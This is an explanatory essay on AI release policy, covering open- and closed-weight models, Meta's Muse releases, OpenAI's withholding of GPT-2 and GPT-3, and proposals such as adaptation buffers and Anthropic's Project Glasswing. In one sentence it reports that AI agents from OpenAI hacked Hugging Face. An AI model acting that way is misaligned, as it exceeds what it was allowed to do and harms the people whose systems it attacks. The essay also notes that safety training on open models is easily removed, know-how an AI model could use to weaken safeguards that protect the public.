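# Whether to withhold flagship AI models from open release while publishing older ones

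## What it means to publish or withhold a model

A company can let outsiders use its AI model in two main ways. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and get answers. People in the field call a downloadable model open-weight and one offered only through an app or API closed.

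Developers, governments and researchers disagree about which models should be open. Their dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, and each developer's flagship, the most capable model it has released. One common proposal is to publish older or smaller models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and withhold the flagships.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did something close to this in October 2026. On the 12th it launched its flagship, Muse Wonder, as a closed model, and three days later it published the weights of an older model under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the older model as Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) already compares the flagship with a version 1.3. So Meta had at least two newer models when it published version 1.2.

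### Weights, data and code

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, also called parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Anyone who has the file can run the model without further contact with Meta. The hardware is expensive but ordinary: two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. (At one byte per weight the model fills 816 gigabytes, which is why one machine will not do.)

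A person with a model's weights can run the model and change its behaviour by training it further. Rebuilding it from scratch requires the training data and the training code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, therefore reserves the term "open source" for releases that include all three, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute Ai2. Lambert counts Meta's Muse models as open-weight only. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the training data.

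Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source AI.

Licences differ too. Some developers use permissive terms such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, modify and sell the model. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, which lets many developers use the model for free. Lambert notes that businesses selling access to it need a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold, and that Meta also attaches an acceptable-use policy. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from certain documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks.

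Developers restrict closed models to different degrees. When Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered API access only to selected partners, in a "private preview" (Fortune, 2026). It released Muse Wonder directly on the general API, but limited a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, to subscribers of its coding product. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) argues that the words "open" and "closed" hide separate choices about weights, data, code, computing power and operating records, each with its own drawbacks. This is right, but the weights matter most in deciding whether to withhold a model, because a developer that publishes them gives up practical control over how the model is used.

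### What the developer loses and the users gain

While a model stays closed, every request passes through servers the developer controls. Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut down the accounts that send them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Filters, monitoring and account bans make up most of a closed model's safeguards. The rest is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.

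Refusal training is the only safeguard included in a downloaded model file, so Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety post-training. Post-training is further training of an existing base model that changes its behaviour and can raise its abilities. Meta also reports that the model met its release thresholds, the levels of risk above which the company will not allow publication. But anyone with a copy can also do post-training. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, and the free customisation software that Meta points its users to would work equally well for this.

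Some oversight remains in practice. Most people cannot afford two high-end Macs to run Muse Spark Open themselves, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks host it and sell access. These hosts can screen requests and ban customers much as Meta could. But they can only police their own customers, and a person who wants to avoid scrutiny can choose a laxer host or buy the hardware. Meta could also, in principle, sue someone who breaks the terms of its licence, but Lambert observes that courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

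Publication is also irreversible. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August 2026 and could have kept it closed indefinitely, but it cannot undo the release of 15 October. If it asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to take down the files, copies already on private disks would still work. Nobel and colleagues point out that a developer cannot patch those copies either. If Meta finds a dangerous flaw in Muse Wonder, it can repair the model for all users at once. If it finds one in Muse Spark Open, it can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw will not. The same problem arose with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required monitoring and other duties after release, and Nobel and colleagues note that no developer of a published frontier model could have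 met them.

A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model has a reason to wait, because it can still publish the model later but can never withdraw it once published. Many experts therefore favour staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, from selected users to general access and sometimes to published weights. The case for waiting is weaker when people can already download an equally capable model from someone else, because one more release then changes little.

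Much of a published model's appeal to users is that its developer no longer controls it. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to inspect a model, modify it, keep data private and control how it runs. In July 2026, for example, security researchers tested Grok Build, a coding tool from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), on a 12-gigabyte code repository. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes to the company's cloud storage, although the task needed only 192 kilobytes. The company switched the uploads off and promised to delete the data, but outsiders could not check the deletion. A programmer who runs both the tool and the model on a machine without a network connection can keep code private without relying on such a promise.

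The safeguards on closed models can also block people with good purposes. After AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use a model to analyse the attack. Its questions set off the security filters of closed models, so it used an open one.

### Three release rules that give different answers

"Publish the weaker models and withhold the best" sounds like one rule. In practice people use it for at least three.

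Under a generation rule, a developer publishes a model once it has a newer one. Under a size rule, it publishes a smaller version of its flagship, often at the same time, and keeps the large model closed. Under a comparison rule, it may publish any model weaker than the best one already available elsewhere, regardless of age or size.

These rules can give opposite answers for the same model, as Muse Spark 1.2 shows. Meta launched it closed and promised five days later, on 10 August 2026, to publish it, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. On the day of that promise, a generation rule would have required Meta to withhold the model because it was Meta's newest. A size rule would also have required this, because Meta had a smaller model to offer. This was the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, which Meta derived from Muse Spark and published that same day. A comparison rule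 would have allowed Meta to publish Muse Spark at once, because Meta was still trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026).

By 15 October the answer under the generation rule had changed to yes, since Meta now had Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. The answer under the size rule had become debatable. Muse Spark was now the smaller model, because Meta built Muse Wonder on a larger base model, but few people would call Muse Spark's 816 billion parameters small. Both answers changed because Meta had launched other models. The safety training that Meta added to Muse Spark 1.2 before publishing it doesn't affect the answer under either rule.

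Each rule has a weakness. A generation rule depends on how fast a company replaces its models, and a company far ahead of its rivals could publish its previous model and still release the most capable open weights in the world. Size is a poor guide to ability because developers keep learning to get more out of small models. A comparison rule comes closest to tracking marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available models and tools, but it requires a definition of "available elsewhere". A closed model with filters and account bans restricts a criminal in ways that a downloaded model does not, so a model can trail the best closed system and still be the strongest one that anybody can run without supervision.

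A comparison rule also requires choosing a test. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of real software-engineering problems, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. But Kimi K3 entered in first place on a ranking of how well models build websites, based on blind votes by developers. Mozilla reports both results. Under a comparison rule, Moonshot could publish Kimi K3 if the test were software engineering, but not if it were web design. To apply the rule to dangerous abilities such as hacking, someone would first have to test the models for those abilities.

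### Who publishes what in late 2026

The large American developers mostly keep their flagships closed and publish lesser models. OpenAI sells access to its GPT models and in August 2025 published a separate family, gpt-oss, under Apache 2.0. Google keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes the Gemma family. Lambert notes that the terms for earlier Gemma versions let Google restrict use remotely, and that Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, publishes its Nemotron models with much of their data.

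Chinese developers are more willing to publish their best work. Moonshot published Kimi K3, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, and Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for its Qwen models. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. By mid-October, closed models held the top eight places, though open ones still trailed by only a few months.

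Meta has changed its policy twice. It built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models, then launched Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and in August announced that it would publish weights again. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the preceding six weeks, without naming it. The lab is almost certainly Meta, because the dates fit and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* describes the August announcement as a return to the company's old strategy. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the move as an answer to Chinese open models and a protest against control of AI by a handful of companies.

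Meta has only partly returned to open release. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, has said the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Fried reports that Meta would not say whether it will ever publish a Muse Wonder model.

xAI comes closest to having a stated generation rule, and its record is mixed. It published Grok 1 in March 2024. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year, and Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, as Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported. The Grok 2.5 weights came with a custom licence that limits commercial derivatives, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. In February 2026, when the six months were up, Musk answered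 "Yes" to a question on X about whether Grok 3 would become open, TechBriefly (2026) reported.

The company does not seem to have published Grok 3. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that it was still unpublished a year after the promise. That is thin evidence, but there is no sign of a release. The company did publish the code of Grok Build in July 2026, but this is a tool for using models and contains no model weights. By August its flagship was Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), so a generation rule would have allowed Grok 3's release long before. Such a rule permits publication but does not require it, so people who rely on the release of older models depend on the developer's goodwill.

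There are three main positions on which models developers should publish. Some people favor a compromise in which developers publish older or smaller models and keep their flagships closed, at least until the developers understand the risks. Others want the strongest models open as well. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit this by default and restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. A third group would decide based on a model's dangerous abilities, some of which have military uses, and would keep closed any model that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

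## How OpenAI came to withhold GPT-3, and the proposals to publish it

GPT-3 is a natural candidate for people who want developers to publish old models. OpenAI announced it in May 2020 and has long since replaced it with far stronger models, but does not appear to have published its weights as of December 2026. The company has given both safety and money as reasons for keeping it closed. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024, and the case made public an unusual amount of its leaders' private correspondence, which outsiders can use to check those reasons.

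### Early doubts about openness

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to spread the benefits of AI widely. Its founders never planned to publish everything. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of their correspondence, includes a June 2015 message in which Sam Altman, now the chief executive, expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". That November, Altman proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

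On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded to colleagues a note whose writer warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) names the writer as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which Musk saw as OpenAI's most dangerous rival.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within an hour. He assumed that AI might improve very suddenly once it reached a certain level (a "hard takeoff") and that a safe AI would be harder to build than an unsafe one. If both were true, a lab that published everything would make it easy for someone with a lot of hardware and few scruples to build an unsafe one. So as AI came closer, Sutskever wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". In his view, the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone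 should benefit from AI once it existed, and OpenAI was free to keep the science to itself. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic, but that may be too strong. Two months after Sutskever's email, Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for Wired saying that giving research away was the best approach for the world in the short term, though perhaps not for "a potentially dangerous technology". A statement drafted for the press is weaker evidence than a private email. Still, the emails show that OpenAI's leaders had a safety argument for becoming less open years before they had a model to sell.

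The commercial argument came later. By early 2017 the company had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, according to a timeline OpenAI (2024) published in response to Musk's lawsuit. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, warned Musk that a lab too poor to compete with Google might be helping it "for free" by working in the open, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns.

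### GPT-2 and the misuse that OpenAI feared

In February 2019, a month before that announcement, OpenAI withheld a model for the first time. The model, GPT-2, was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters but not the full version with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the larger one for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was the right one. It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, but intended the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

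Some researchers thought this was a wise precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays on both sides. One, *OpenAI*, asked the company to open-source the model. Another, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision, arguing that AI research could only be sustained if researchers considered the effects of what they released.

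OpenAI then published larger versions in steps, starting with 355 million parameters in May, followed by 774 million in August and the full model in November. This let it watch what people did with the smaller versions before deciding on the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's public warning may have caused some of the interest that worried the company.

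Outside partners showed that misuse was at least possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies got GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, by training it further on extremist writing. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model, and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

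This record is weak evidence that withholding the full GPT-2 model prevented anything. It is also weak evidence that there was nothing to prevent, because OpenAI could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing, and most people did not have the full model during the months of monitoring. GPT-2 was probably not good enough to be worth abusing. Even on familiar topics it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, so someone who wanted thousands of convincing phishing emails would have had to check every one.

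The delay held for a while. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full version. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had held back their own larger models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish one, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could not work in the long term, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could rebuild it.

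Five years later, a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train from scratch, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was commenting on an essay by Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Clark compared the problem to financial trading, where a person can correctly predict what will happen but has little chance of predicting when. That seems a fair verdict on 2019, since language models did become useful to criminals and propagandists, though not with GPT-2.

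### GPT-3 becomes a product

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI offered it through an API, at first only to selected users. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The model was so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, whereas a small business could afford the API. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

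Developers had to pass a review by OpenAI before an application built on GPT-3 could go live. OpenAI asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with abuse. It considered applications especially risky if they let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. It suggested limits on length and topic, filters, and a human check on the output. It also promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

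Safety concerns could justify this stricter policy even though GPT-2 had caused no visible trouble. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more coherent, and GPT-3's output was much more coherent than GPT-2's. But the new policy also differed from the earlier one in a way that suited a business. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and published the full weights after nine months, whereas it spoke of broadening access to GPT-3 over time but set out no plan to publish the weights.

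Microsoft, which had already invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, was the one outsider to get a copy of GPT-3, which it licensed in September 2020. Musk complained publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". In a private message the next month, which The Verge lists among the trial exhibits, Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was the way to get them "with the least compromise". He added that OpenAI could still offer everyone access through the API. Musk advised OpenAI to at least change its name. Altman explained the deal by OpenAI's need for money, although sharing the model with Microsoft did not undermine the misuse argument, since Microsoft could police its own customers too.

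Other developers soon trained open models the same size as GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. In July BigScience, an international project coordinated by Hugging Face, published the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM for anyone to download, under a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses. Neither model was a copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI had meanwhile improved with post-training. Still, by the summer of 2022, withholding GPT-3 no longer kept models of roughly that kind from the public.

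### The 2022 plan to publish a GPT-3 equivalent

That summer the startup Stability AI also published Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on a home computer. It was hugely popular, and OpenAI's leaders worried that Stability would do the same with language models.

On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board a proposal to build a new language model with about the ability of GPT-3, small enough to run on consumer hardware, and release it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would help to "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in the Musk case.

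The plan, a size rule in the terms used above, makes sense as a competitive strategy. A startup that spends millions on a language model hopes to attract users, attention and investors. If OpenAI has already given away a model that is as good, the startup gains little by publishing its own, and investors have less reason to pay for it. OpenAI could afford to give a model away because it would still be selling better ones.

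In 2020, OpenAI called an API "inherently safer" than an open model. Two years later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to publish a model as capable as GPT-3 soon, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Altman may have concluded by then that models of this level were not very dangerous, which would have been reasonable after two years of watching people use one. The wish to discourage similar releases could also have had a safety motive, if a weak free model would keep other groups from publishing stronger ones. A safety motive for wanting to deprive new efforts of funding is much harder to find, unless Altman thought that fewer competitors would mean a slower and more careful race. The quoted passage doesn't make that argument, but it is only a few sentences from a longer discussion.

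Other leaders had similar ideas. Heath's column for The Verge, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), reproduces messages from 2022 between Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever, who in 2016 had made the safety case for closing, worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was not going far enough "to really hurt stability".

Murati wrote that OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards among a large and growing group of developers, and that it should bring its technology to as many people as possible, which would also help it keep its lead and reduce competition. But Murati objected to rushing out a release within weeks "at any cost" because of a rumour that Stability was about to open a similar model, and wrote that doing so was "not in line at all with my motivations".

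OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. After GPT-2, it released no open-weight language models until the gpt-oss family in August 2025.

### Proposals to publish GPT-3 itself

Altman's email concerned a new model with GPT-3's abilities. The idea of publishing GPT-3 itself surfaced in 2023, when Raza Habib, head of the startup Humanloop, wrote up a discussion with Altman. Fortune (2023) reported the main point, that a chip shortage was holding back OpenAI's products. Habib also wrote that OpenAI was considering open-sourcing GPT-3. According to him, it had hesitated partly because it doubted that many people or companies could host such a large model. This is a second-hand account of an informal conversation, and OpenAI did not go on to publish GPT-3.

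The doubt about hosting repeats one of OpenAI's reasons from 2020, which was fair then but no longer is. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 would take up 350 gigabytes, so it would fit in the memory of one of the two Mac Studios that together can hold Muse Spark Open. It would run slowly because, unlike Muse Spark Open, it uses all of its parameters for every word, but a university department could easily host it.

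In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong open model, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights. Altman answered that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. In the full answer, which Willison gives, he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not the company's highest priority.

The change also had a business case. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) that value was moving from models to the systems that companies build around them. With an open-weight model, OpenAI could reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. But these customers would want a good current model, such as gpt-oss, and would have had no use for GPT-3, so the new strategy gave OpenAI no reason to release its older models.

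Some users have asked OpenAI to do so anyway. In *Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user asks for the weights of text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI retired in January 2024. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The user argues that the model has no customers left and poses no competitive risk, and that researchers could study it as one of the first large models trained this way. The user also cites gpt-oss and xAI's release of Grok 1 as precedents.

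The research argument for publishing GPT-3 and its descendants is stronger than it may look, because scientists published many experiments on these models while the API offered them, and nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat those experiments on the originals. BLOOM and OPT-175B are not substitutes for this purpose, since a researcher who wants to know why text-davinci-003 behaved in a certain way needs access to that model.

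### Safety and commercial motives

In a March 2024 comment to the US government on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) described the GPT-2 release as an experiment that gave it the confidence to publish. It also repeated its 2020 reasons for selling access to GPT-3, which were revenue and control over misuse, and added that years of running the API had taught it how people misuse models of that level. Its best example involved two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which hackers working for several governments had used until OpenAI and Microsoft found them and cut them off. If the hackers had been using downloaded weights, OpenAI might not have noticed them.

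This is good evidence that keeping a flagship closed has some safety value, but it is a much weaker explanation for why GPT-3 stayed closed. In the same comment, OpenAI wrote that even its most capable models were not rated as especially risky, and that a test of GPT-4 had found no significant marginal risk of helping someone create a biological threat. GPT-3 was four years old by then and far weaker than those models. If OpenAI believed its own assessment, it had little safety reason to keep withholding GPT-3.

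Musk's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons, not for safety, according to The Decoder. When the trial opened in April 2026, Musk's lawyer accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity whose mission was "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI dismissed the case as sour grapes. It had itself published the 2016 exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to less openness from the start (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*).

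Both sides chose their documents to win a lawsuit, and Musk owns a competing company. Still, the documents suggest that OpenAI had both safety and commercial motives. Sutskever made his argument before OpenAI had any revenue to protect, and the company released GPT-2 in full within a year. But OpenAI listed money first among its reasons for withholding GPT-3, and by 2022 its leaders were discussing openness largely as a way to hold off competitors. Commercial motives seem to have become more important as the models became more valuable.

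Neither motive explains very well why GPT-3 is still closed. OpenAI stopped selling text-davinci-003 almost three years ago. It may have unstated reasons, such as the risk that researchers would find copyrighted text in the model's output and give new evidence to the publishers who are suing the company. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had little reason to bother. Publishing an old model takes staff time, earns nothing and carries a small chance of embarrassment, and open source was not the company's highest priority in 2025.

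## The case for closed flagships and open older models

OpenAI had mixed reasons for withholding GPT-3, but a developer with no commercial motive could still have good reason to keep its newest model closed and publish it later. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody understands the dangers of the newest model well, because nobody has used such a capable model before.
2. Publication is irreversible, so a developer that misjudges those dangers cannot correct the mistake.
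3. While the model stays closed, the developer can watch for misuse and other people can prepare defences.
4. Once defences and rival models have caught up, publishing the older model gives the public most of the benefits of openness and adds little risk.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is good evidence that new models have poorly understood dangers. It could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. A developer that trains a model to program better may therefore also make it better at hacking, and will learn how much better only by testing it.

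Few people dispute that publishing a model is irreversible. There is more disagreement about how much delaying publication achieves and whether the older model is safe to publish afterward.

A developer can learn about misuse while its model is closed, as OpenAI did when government hackers used GPT-4, but only if the public has access. If it admits only fifty vetted companies, it will learn little about what criminals would do. Much of what it learns also goes into filters and account bans, which it cannot enforce once the weights are published. So monitoring helps a developer decide whether to publish a model but does little to make the published model safe. The case for delay depends mainly on what defenders do with the time.

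### What Hassabis and Amodei propose

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, comes close to endorsing the whole argument. In 2024 he suggested that labs might publish only models about a year behind the frontier. In *Demis Hassabis*, a later video interview, he predicted that open models would be "probably one step back from the absolute frontier", because other developers usually need about six months to reproduce the leading labs' ideas.

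Google's own release policy seems to be based more on practical concerns. In an April 2026 interview transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), Hassabis said that nobody has enough spare computing power to build two frontier models with different attributes. Google publishes the small models it designs for phones, glasses and robots because they are vulnerable anyway once they are on devices. Hassabis also said that a frontier model's abilities reach very small models within six months to a year. This supports the claim that the public can get most of the benefits from lesser models. It also means a small open model may soon have the abilities that made the developer withhold its flagship.

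In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the government. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, but would exempt models below the frontier. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models that no government controls could have today's hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

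The exemption is a weak point. The standards body would regularly update its definition of a frontier model, so a model could drop out of the category because newer ones had overtaken it, even though it was still as capable as when it was new.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cares more about what a model can do than about its age. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that he also opposed a US ban on Chinese models because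 "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei considers open models riskier than closed ones because developers have trouble applying safeguards to them, according to Constellation Research's summary of his post (*Anthropic*). He wants tests before release and, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), a federal agency that could block a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Under this approach, a developer could publish a new model immediately if it were harmless, while a dangerous model might have to stay closed however old it became.

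Hassabis and Amodei both built companies that sell access to closed models, so the argument suits their interests. Anthropic withholds its flagship models, as the argument recommends, but it does not appear to have published the weights of even its earliest Claude models, which must by now be far below any level it considers dangerous.

### The adaptation buffer

In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave the clearest account of what a delay is for. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who is now at Meta. They wanted to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

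Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that nonproliferation would fail because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast. The first company to reach it may need a world-class computing cluster, but often only a couple of years later somebody can do the same on a good gaming chip at home. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but the level of ability needed to attack a power grid is fixed, and more people can reach it every year. The government would have to watch more and more people and would still miss some.

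Toner supports keeping the newest models private for months or years, but only to gain time to prepare. This time, called the adaptation buffer, runs from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability to when it becomes widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting better, so that preparation starts earlier.

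For cyberattacks, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological attacks, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations.

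Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence. Suppose researchers foresee a capability six months before a closed model has it, and open models match that model a year later. Defenders then have eighteen months, which is enough time to finish a defence that takes a year but not one that takes three.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that as the number of developers grows, it becomes less feasible to control which AI systems people build and how those systems spread, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They recommend adaptation as a complement to these controls.

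A careful developer can't decide when the buffer ends. Even if Anthropic kept Mythos closed for ten years, the buffer would end as soon as Moonshot or Z.ai published a model equally good at hacking. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open models were only months behind closed ones in this field, and concluded that defenders have "a short window to prepare".

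### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use such a buffer with Project Glasswing. When it announced Mythos Preview, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The eleven launch partners were the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

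Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It did not plan to release the model to the public. It wanted to offer models of the same class later, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous output. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these before Anthropic described them.

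On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that this was urgent because it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. It added that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

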